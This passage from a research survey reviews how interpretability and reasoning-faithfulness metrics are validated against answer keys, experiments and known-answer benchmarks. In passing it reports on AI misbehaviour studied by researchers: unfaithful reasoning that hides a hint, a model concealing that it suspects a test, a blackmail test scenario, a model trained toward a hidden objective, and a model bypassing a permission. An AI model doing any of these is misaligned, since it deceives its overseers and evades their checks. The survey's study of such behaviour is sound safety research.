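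| Model judge (GPT-4o mini) | 0.68 | 0.83 |

On wrong answers, no calculated metric did detectably better than chance, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. The model judge did better, scoring 0.68 with four models pooled, but between 0.60 and 0.66 for each model separately.

The step-removal metric averages how much the probability of the answer changes when each step is deleted, and treats a bigger change as a sign of faithfulness. On right answers, traces that the annotators called faithful averaged 0.23, while those they called after-the-fact justifications averaged 0.41, the opposite of what the metric assumes. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved a problem can solve it again when a step is missing, whereas a justification built around a given answer is easier to disrupt. If so, the metric measures how much the answer depends on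 the text.

The annotators' labels could also be at fault, so Angdembay and colleagues built a test set that didn't depend on them. They took problems a model had answered wrongly, added a hint at the correct answer, and kept the traces where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. One of these traces derives the hinted answer so coherently that no reader could tell it from an ordinary solution. The step-removal metric again gave results in the wrong direction, 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen.

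This support is useful but not fully independent. The honest traces came from problems the models could already solve, where deleting a step should matter least. The hint may also have been unnecessary, because Llama solved 59% of the hinted problems when it tried again without a hint.

The 69% figure is less certain than the difference between right and wrong answers. The counts in the original FaithCoT-Bench paper give a share of about 52%. The number of unfaithful traces with right answers fell from 185 in the paper to 107 in the release, even though the total number of traces grew. Angdembay and colleagues couldn't recover the old labels to repeat their analysis. They also think the annotators could probably see whether each answer was correct, which may have made wrong answers look less faithful.

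The release also had a documentation error. Each trace has one of four codes that combine faithfulness with correctness, and the documentation swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers. Angdembay and colleagues found the error by comparing the codes with the stored answers, and confirmed it by reproducing the accuracy figures in the original paper. The maintainers corrected the documentation on 27 July 2026. The labels weren't affected, but anyone who relied on the documentation would have drawn conclusions about correct answers from incorrect ones, and vice versa.

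### Faithfulness to a document

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had annotators judge whether each step of a trace follows from a text given to the model. They call this context faithfulness and distinguish it from process faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects how the model decided. Suppose a passage gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, and a step gives 1923. The step is unfaithful to the passage, but it is faithful to the process if the model used the wrong date in its reasoning.

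Four annotators worked in two pairs. The members of each pair labelled every step independently, using the source text and a fixed list of error types, and a fifth person settled disagreements. Their kappa was 0.82 for whether a step was faithful and 0.75 for the type of error. This agreement is impressive because the researchers chose the 437 traces largely for their difficulty, drawing on cases where three language models had disagreed.

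Labeling is easier in GRACE than in FaithCoT-Bench because all the evidence is in the text. Two annotators who disagree about the bridge can look up the date in the passage. In FaithCoT-Bench, if they disagree about whether a model chose its answer before writing its reasons, rereading the trace won't settle it, and discussion may only bring their guesses closer together. The two benchmarks report similar kappas, but agreement is good evidence that the labels are correct only in GRACE.

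GRACE's labels are therefore a good reference for a tool that checks reasoning against documents. They also identify problems that checking only final answers would miss, since 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. But they can't validate tests of what the model computed, such as early answering or step removal. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that both expert-labelled traces and tasks built to reveal intermediate computation remain tied to particular settings, so success in one setting may not carry over to another.

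## Expert analyses and experiments on the model as answer keys

Researchers have tested automated tools against published experiments on a model's components, because these experiments are better evidence of what the model computes than annotators' readings of its written reasoning. If an explanation predicts the result of an experiment, researchers can also run that experiment and use the model's behaviour as the answer key.

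### Published circuits

The two main kinds of component in a language model's layers are attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and MLPs, the blocks of neurons that process it there. A circuit combines several of these components. Researchers traced one by hand in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some of its heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from that name, and a group called name movers copies "Mary" to the end.

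Software can now do much of the work of finding which components belong to a circuit, but explaining them still largely requires human analysis, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent to explain these components and tested it on six published circuits.

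| Task | Example of what the model must do | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Complete the Mary and John sentence | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | Finish "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32 | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | Add "O" to "CE" for Chief Executive Officer | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
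| Coloured objects | Give the colour of one of several listed objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Name the object in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time. It could look up which tokens a head attends to and which words the component's output favours. It could also replace that output with the output from a different prompt and see how the prediction changed, a technique called activation patching. After each round it wrote several hypotheses and chose the next experiments, averaging 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function. In a one-shot system used for comparison, Claude received a fixed set of results and wrote an explanation in a single pass.

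GPT-5 judged each explanation by choosing the best match from the published descriptions of the circuit's groups. The explanation counted as correct if the original researchers had put the component in that group. A separate score compared the groupings directly, without a judge. Both systems did fairly well but rarely matched the experts perfectly, and the agent's extra freedom did not consistently improve the results.

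Choosing from a short list makes the task easier. The greater-than circuit has only two groups, one containing all the MLPs and the other all the heads, so a system could group the components perfectly by type, without any information about what they do.

### Errors and gaps in the answer key

The published analysis of Pythia-160M describes one head as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. This doesn't quite refute the published label, which describes the head's role in sentences like the one about Mary and John. But an agent that didn't call it a previous-token head would lose marks, even though its description may be more accurate.

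The entity-tracking circuit has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its published analysis labels 40 heads as value fetchers, which should attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples and reported that only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time. One head did so in 2% of cases. The label may describe the group's combined effect well but be wrong about many of the individual heads.

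Answer keys are also incomplete. When the agent studied one of the name mover heads, it tried prompts about companies as well as people and concluded that the head works only for human names. The published description doesn't cover companies, so this finding can't affect the agent's score. The one-shot system couldn't run such a test, but its explanation can get the same score with much less evidence.

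The most serious problem is that the model may already know the answers. Claude recited the GPT-2 small circuit when asked about it without any experimental results. The reply that Haklay and colleagues reproduce lists 16 of the 18 heads under their published roles and has two wrong entries. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. The problem would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analyses and mostly avoided the original paper's terms. Although Claude effectively had the answers, neither system reproduced the circuit perfectly.

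Claude did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but it still guessed an algorithm much like the published one. Because so few circuits have been studied well, and all of them are for simple tasks, an informed guess can get much of the answer right.

### Memory or evidence

To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results it received for the GPT-2 small circuit:

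corrupted result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude gets the real results at α = 0 and the same numbers attached to the wrong tokens at α = 1. A system working purely from memory would score equally well at every α. Both systems' accuracy fell substantially once α rose above 0.7, so they must have been using the results to some extent.

Below that level, accuracy barely changed. The gaps might have been filled from memory, or the real pattern might still have been visible. Suppose a head gives 0.85 of its attention to the recipient's name. At α = 0.6, the name keeps about 0.34, while a random token gets about 0.51. If the shuffling differs from prompt to prompt, the random token changes but the recipient's name is always there. A careful reader could then find the pattern without relying on memory.

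The experiment also doesn't show how much memory helped when the results were clean. Claude could have recalled the published roles, checked them against the results, and abandoned them only when the results stopped making sense. A more direct test would label one head's results with another head's number, so that Claude's memory and the evidence supported different answers.

### Swapping attention heads

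Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should hardly affect the model. One set of a head's weights determines where it attends, and another determines what it passes on from there. The researchers swapped each set separately between two heads and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

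distance = ½ × (√JSD after swapping where the heads attend + √JSD after swapping what they pass on)

They did this for every pair of heads in a circuit, on 40 prompts per task. They then rated each grouping of the heads by its average silhouette score. For one head, this is

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score approaches 1 for tight, well-separated groups and is negative when heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

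| Circuit | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent's groups, average | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.739 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.034 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.506 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.318 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.378 |

The last column shows how closely the silhouette score tracks expert judgment. Haklay and colleagues ranked the systems' groupings by silhouette and by agreement with the expert groups, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.739 means that the rankings agree on about 87% of pairs, and 0.034 means they agree on about 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

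The result for Pythia-160M may be near zero because four of its seven published groups contain a single head, and a lone head has no distance to the rest of its group. But the experts' grouping could also be wrong, and the correlation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The experts' grouping may also be wrong for acronyms, where it scored 0.16 and each system's best grouping scored 0.30. With only eight heads, the higher score could come from a better analysis or from luck.

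Even a reliable swap test would check only how the agent groups the heads. If the agent put the name movers together but described them as punctuation detectors, the silhouette score would be the same. Two heads in different layers might also do the same job on differently encoded information, in which case swapping them would disrupt the model. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

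### Testing neuron explanations on the model

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* audits OpenAI's neuron explanations, using a sample of 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each explanation, such as "days of the week", the researchers had GPT-3.5 list words that fit and write a sentence around each, then tested whether the neuron activated. They checked the generated sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, to see whether the explanation covered them.

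The new test exposes mistakes that the original scoring could easily miss. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original test used ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages will reveal the error. The new test deliberately includes sentences with "2001", where the explanation wrongly predicts that the neuron will activate.

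Some of the real errors were similar. A neuron explained as responding to "small or minor changes" activated about as strongly on big or major ones. A "days of the week" neuron also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended not to activate on days without "on" before them.

Across the 300 neurons, accuracy on the new test had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so a score of 0.95 is no reason to trust an explanation more than one with 0.8. The simulation score could still be useful across all neurons, since those in the sample all scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.

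In the second test, the researchers checked whether the model uses these neurons as their explanations imply. Suppose GPT-2 XL reads "The year after 2023 is", but one neuron's activation is replaced with the value it had when the model read "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2001. The researchers ran tests like this on groups of neurons with similar explanations, using tasks that the model already performed perfectly and that involved numbers, verbs, places and other concepts.

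Intervening on neurons chosen by their explanations worked about as well as intervening on neurons chosen at random, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Interventions worked far more often when the neurons were chosen because their activations best tracked the relevant words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect. The explanations therefore did little better than chance because they were a poor guide to which neurons mattered, not because no small group of neurons controls the answer.

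Even so, no single neuron changed the model's answer in any of the tested tasks. An explanation could therefore correctly describe a neuron's small contribution and still fail this test.

### How Anthropic checked Natural Language Autoencoders

Newer tools write a description of whatever a model represents at a given token, instead of attaching a fixed label to each feature. Anthropic's version is the Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA), introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two adapted copies of the model. One receives an activation vector and writes a few short passages about it. The other reads only that text and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

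fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

Always guessing the average vector would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The text could score well without being true or even readable, since the two copies could develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

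They then tested whether the descriptions contained facts that the activations should encode, using five tasks with known answers. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. A language model could do well on these tasks just by reading the original text, so the results show that the descriptions contain true information but don't show that the NLA finds anything a reader would miss.

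The descriptions also contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and a claim that recurred at several tokens was more likely to be true.

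Anyone can check claims about the input against the text, but checking claims about what the model is planning or thinking requires experiments. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed vectors from both versions and added the difference to the activation. In roughly half the attempts, this changed the rhyme as intended.

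That is weaker support than it seems, because adding a "mouse" vector might produce a mouse whatever the model had been planning. A second experiment partly addresses this objection by editing the description of a reward rather than the answer itself. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way, odd answers became much more common.

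An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They looked for independent evidence and found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

Anthropic particularly wants to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so. Nobody can look up the right answer, so the researchers changed things that should affect the suspicion and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed too. They compared test transcripts with real use, steered the model's internal representation of being tested up and down, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The measure moved in the expected direction each time, although some of the differences produced by rewriting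 were within the noise. This is the kind of construct validation Cronbach and Meehl described. The steering experiment is probably the best part, since descriptions of test transcripts might mention tests simply because the prompts look like exam questions.

A language model judged which descriptions showed awareness of a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with it 97% of the time. This validates the language model's reading of the descriptions, which people can judge well, but not the accuracy of the descriptions. In a test where the model being studied could blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure showed less awareness than that model expressed openly. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each transcript, and they recommend using the measure to make comparisons, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

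The researchers also gave NLAs to agents investigating a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Agents with NLAs found the root cause even without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. A language model graded the agents' reports. The researchers had adjusted its instructions until its grades matched their own on 22 reports, so that agreement is weak evidence that it grades other reports accurately.

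### Predicting the effect of prompt edits

Three of the NLA researchers also worked on a much less favourable test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tools help someone predict how changing a model's prompt would change its behaviour.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B read a function called randomNum(max, min) and said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. The model made this type of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating agent changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in just 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names evidently caused most of the errors.

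The researchers automated this process with a system called CHIVE, which finds unexpected behaviour, mostly in response to real users' prompts, and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. They use only the measured effect of each edit as an answer key, because the explanations CHIVE writes for each behaviour may be partly wrong. An edit counts as having an effect if it changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change is 15 points or less.

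The gap between 15 and 50 helps because the frequencies are noisy. If a behaviour occurs half the time, chance alone typically moves the difference between two sets of 30 responses by about 13 points, or about 22 points with sets of 10. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reuses the CHIVE process with 10 responses per prompt to make training data, so some of its labels are probably wrong.

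In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would matter. It had either no tools or up to five calls to one of three tools: an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), an NLA, or an SAE with written explanations of its features. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other predictors. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 edits for Gemma.

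| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No predictor did better with a tool than with the transcript, and Gemini did noticeably worse with two of the tools. Changing the number of tool calls didn't help, nor did an overnight run in which another Claude model tried to find better prompts and settings. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3 8B.

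The tools did affect the predictions. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the edits that had an effect and 10% of those that didn't, usually to "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the first group and rose from 74% to 81% on the second, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but a language model judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 edits that mattered (0.6%). Sometimes the descriptions suggested the wrong cause. In one case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Given only the transcript, Opus had leaned slightly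 towards the correct answer.

NLAs might still be useful for suggesting causes that nobody had considered. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with four examples from the NLA paper, including the Russian replies. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The cause found with the NLA was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every combination of model and behaviour. However, the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes and may have unintentionally made them easier to guess.

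### What prediction can miss

A tool can describe a model's internal state correctly without helping anyone predict the effect of editing the prompt. For example, an NLA might correctly report that a model represents the user as Russian, but that might not show whether the model would still reply in Russian if the word "vodka" were removed. The CHIVE test would give the tool no credit for the correct report.

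The test also favours readers of the transcript, because every cause in it is something in the prompt that an investigator could edit. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the team's summary of the study, a co-author argues that interpretability tools are most promising where such edits are hard to make. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it suspects a test. To check this, a researcher would need a scenario that looked real to the model and gave it a chance to do serious harm, which is very difficult to build. The co-author still counts the result as evidence against the tools, because some of the causes were far from obvious and a good tool could have revealed them.

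The best achievable score is also unknown. Some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without running them, so an AUROC of 0.81 might be close to the best possible or well short of it. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the tools change the model's activations, because that would come close to running the experiment. The negative result therefore doesn't cover methods such as activation patching.

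Despite these limits, the result matters for Anthropic's published safety assessments, which include claims about what a model believed, for example that it saw bypassing a permission as legitimate. Such a claim is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it believed otherwise, which is a prediction about a different situation. The summary recommends treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence and, where possible, confirming them by changing the prompt or the activations. It also notes that most of Anthropic's case studies don't compare the tool's findings with what someone could learn from the transcript alone.

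## Tests where the correct explanation is known

If a researcher knows what a neuron responds to, a good metric should score the correct explanation higher than any other. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics this way. Other researchers have made test cases with known answers by writing functions, training networks or editing the facts a model relies on.

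### One framework for many metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues' framework, NeuronEval, reduces an evaluation to two lists of numbers. The activation vector holds the neuron's activation on every input. The concept vector records whether each input contains the concept named in the explanation, according to people, existing labels or another model. A metric is a formula that compares the two. The researchers wrote 19 existing evaluation methods in this form, including the overlap measure from *Network Dissection* and OpenAI's simulation score.

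Some metrics need yes-or-no values, so they count a neuron as active only above a chosen cut-off. Let A be the number of inputs where the neuron is active, C the number that contain the concept, and B the number where both are true. Then

recall = B / A

precision = B / C

intersection over union (IoU) = B / (A + C − B)

Correlation needs no cut-off. It is the Pearson formula used for simulation scores, applied to the whole of both vectors.

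Suppose a neuron activates only on pets, and the test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The activation vector is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

| Explanation | Concept vector | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
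| animal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision gives "dog" and "cat" that score too. Only IoU and correlation single out "pet". Correlation is undefined for "animal" here because every image contains an animal, but adding a photo of a car would make it 0.35. Crowd studies of top activations measure only recall, so "animal" would pass them too.

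### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the two mistakes in the pets example into general tests, modelled on earlier sanity checks for saliency maps. The missing-labels test starts from the correct concept vector and deletes about half of its positive labels at random to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels at random until their number has about doubled, to imitate an explanation that is too broad. A metric's score should fall in both tests.

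The researchers ran the tests on real neurons from image classifiers and GPT-2 models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score, rescaled from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.001 in over 90% of cases in every test. The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score fell, averaged over eight settings.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
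|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Too kind to narrow explanations |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | Too kind to narrow explanations |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Too kind to broad explanations |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Too kind to broad explanations |
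| AUROC | 95% | 59% | Too kind to broad explanations |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | Too kind to broad explanations |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails both |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | Fails both |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines precision across all levels of recall. Mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on the rest. Of the five metrics not shown, three failed and two had mixed results. Precision fell for about half the neurons because deleting labels at random leaves it unchanged on average, so it rises about as often as it falls.

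F1 and IoU passed less convincingly than their averages suggest. In the final layer of a classifier that recognises places, deleting labels lowered these scores for only 57% of neurons. The activation cut-off there probably left each neuron active on only a few images. If far more images contain the concept, deleting half the labels barely changes F1 or IoU.

Mistakes in real explanations aren't random, so the researchers also tried broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database of word relationships, such as "dog" in place of a particular breed. On the neurons they tested, the same metrics passed and failed as with random labels. But balanced accuracy fell for 65% of neurons in the extra-labels test, compared with none when the labels were random, so random labels can make a metric look worse than it would on realistic mistakes.

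### Rare concepts and top-and-random sampling

Most of the failures come from concepts that appear in very few inputs. Suppose a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images and a neuron activates on exactly those 10. If a broader explanation also covers 10 images where the neuron is inactive, half of its positive predictions are wrong, but only 0.1% of its predictions overall are.

| Metric | Correct explanation | Explanation that covers twice as many images |
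|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 |

Accuracy and balanced accuracy barely change because both explanations are correct for the other 9,980 images. F1 and IoU ignore images that have neither the concept nor an active neuron, so these easy cases don't raise the score. This difference matters especially for SAE features, which are meant to activate rarely. A detection score based on balanced accuracy has the same weakness if its non-activating passages are a random sample.

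Correlation handles rare concepts well on the full data, but top-and-random sampling takes that advantage away. In the version that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, half of a 50-item sample came from the top 0.2% of activations and half was random. An overly broad explanation does well on the top half, because it covers everything the correct one does. It loses points only if the random half contains an input that it wrongly covers. If a share γ of all inputs is wrongly covered, the chance of drawing at least one is

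1 − (1 − γ)²⁵

This formula predicts the results for simulated neurons almost exactly.

| Inputs wrongly covered | Chance that the random half contains one | How often the top-and-random score fell | How often the full-data score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| 1% | 22% | 23% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 100% |

Importance sampling can correct the bias, as it does in *Beyond Top Activations*. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in an early version of that paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, that sampling by activation alone, with the right weights, also beat uniform sampling. That would suit language features, for which there may be no quick way to guess the labels. But weighting can't help with errors that never enter the sample. To catch an error that affects one passage in a thousand, researchers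 need many more random passages or deliberate near misses, like the sentences containing "2001" in the audit of OpenAI's neurons.

Generated passages introduce the opposite bias. Researchers might have a language model write passages about snow, then treat every passage in an existing collection as a negative example. Some of those negatives will mention snow, so the concept vector is missing positive labels. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes the same split among current metrics: scores based on generated examples tolerate slightly narrow descriptions, while detection and fuzzing tolerate slightly broad ones. Using both types of metric would catch both mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues found that many pairs of metrics with opposite biases passed the tests when combined, though they call for a more thorough study.

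### Neurons with known concepts

The final layer of an image classifier has one neuron per class, so the correct explanation of the goldfish neuron is "goldfish". Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons like this in a second experiment, along with units trained to detect features of birds and the GPT-2 outputs for common tokens. They scored every neuron with every candidate explanation and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. A perfect result is 1, and guessing would give almost 0.

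The table shows the average over ten settings and the results for two of them. One covers ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the other adds 400 broader categories, such as "dog" alongside individual breeds.

| Metric | Average | Classes only | With broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.904 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 |
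| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.798 | 0.999 | 0.746 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.661 | 0.999 | 0.437 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 | 0.002 | 0.013 |

Top-and-random sampling lowered correlation's average from 0.877 to 0.661. The last two columns also show how much the result depends on which wrong explanations are included. With classes only, almost every metric scores very well, because none of the wrong explanations is a broader version of the right one. When broader categories are added, recall's score drops sharply, so a benchmark with only obviously wrong alternatives would have made recall look like a good metric.

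The ranking of the metrics also depends on the source of the labels. In the three settings where SigLIP supplied them, AUPRC came first and correlation second. The differences were small, but language-model researchers usually rely on labels made by models too, so correlation may not be the best choice for them.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe their sanity checks as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for example, passed both checks even though it depends on a neuron's average activation, which has no bearing on which concept the neuron detects. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in the bird model, cosine similarity's result fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while correlation's result didn't change.

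They also warn that final-layer neurons may differ from hidden ones, because training pushes a goldfish neuron to respond only to goldfish but doesn't require a hidden neuron to match any word. The framework also covers only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output.

### FIND and what followed it

OpenAI's neuron puzzles were only a small set of test cases with known explanations. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced more than 2,000 small generated functions that an explainer can run but not read. Some do arithmetic or rearrange letters. Others return facts, or rate how closely a word relates to a topic. Many include a complication. For example, one returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America.

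An agent built on GPT-4 chose its own inputs, ran each function and described it. It failed on 48% of the functions, often because it missed an exception. For example, one function rated words for their connection to road transport, giving "car" and "bus" 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41 and "train" 0.13. The agent tested all four words but described the function as selective for ground transportation vehicles, a category that includes trains.

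Even when the correct explanation is known, evaluators have to decide how to score an imperfect one. For the letter functions, Schwettmann and colleagues scored the agent's descriptions by showing them to a language model with three input-output pairs, one of which came from the right function. The model picked the right pair 82% of the time, while guessing would give 33%. The agent had also written code for each function, and only 23% of these programs gave the correct output on all ten test inputs. Suppose a function reverses a word and changes "a" to "b", so "apple" becomes "elppb". The description "reverses the word and changes a letter" would be enough to pick out that pair, but too vague to produce the output from the input.

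Another weakness of the functions that rate words is that a language model, Vicuna-13B, computes the ratings. Words that people considered related to a topic got an average rating of 0.85, and unrelated words got 0.08. The ratings match human judgment well but not perfectly, so an explainer can lose points for accurately describing what a function does.

FIND can't test tools that look inside a network, because it doesn't expose how its functions work. Later benchmarks allow such tests. *InterpBench* (2024) trained 86 transformers, the type of network behind language models, to contain circuits known in advance. These circuits are a reliable reference, unlike the hand-traced one in GPT-2 small. On these transformers, an automatic circuit finder called ACDC did much better than an older method called subnetwork probing, but no better than a form of attribution patching.

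*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations for testing SAEs by adding together features from a known dictionary. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a broader one does, as "poodle" requires "dog". A researcher can train an SAE on these activations and compare what it learned with the dictionary.

This makes it possible to test the metrics researchers use to compare SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) did so with 35 SAEs trained on a dictionary of 16,384 features. One metric, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. It switches off the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. When it switched off many features, SAEs with higher true quality tended to score worse.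 The fault also appeared with a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, where the score with 500 features switched off fell as the SAEs trained.

Chanin couldn't test automated explanation scores this way because the artificial features are random directions with no meaning that an explanation could describe.

### Editing the reason for an answer

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) presents a method for written reasoning called Causal Diagnosticity. It controls which explanation is correct by changing the facts a model relies on.

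Take the question "Is Paris the capital of France?" The researchers edit one copy of a model so that it treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another so that it treats London as the capital. Both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons. "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is the true explanation for the first copy and a false one for the second. A faithfulness test run on the first copy should therefore score the Berlin explanation above the London one. Its diagnosticity is

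D = number of pairs where the true explanation scores higher / total number of pairs

For a test that gives graded scores, guessing would produce about 0.50.

The other three tasks are harder to set up.

- **Analogy.** "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to" can lead to "France" because both cities are capitals, or just because each city is in that country. Changing a country's capital is meant to leave only the second reason.
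- **Object counting.** Asked how many of "countertop, grape, kiwifruit" are fruits, a normal model should answer two. So should a model edited to treat countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture, but it counts different items.
- **Multi-hop reasoning.** The edit changes one fact in a chain without changing the answer. Whether Genghis Khan had seven children or eleven, he still had more than Julius Caesar.

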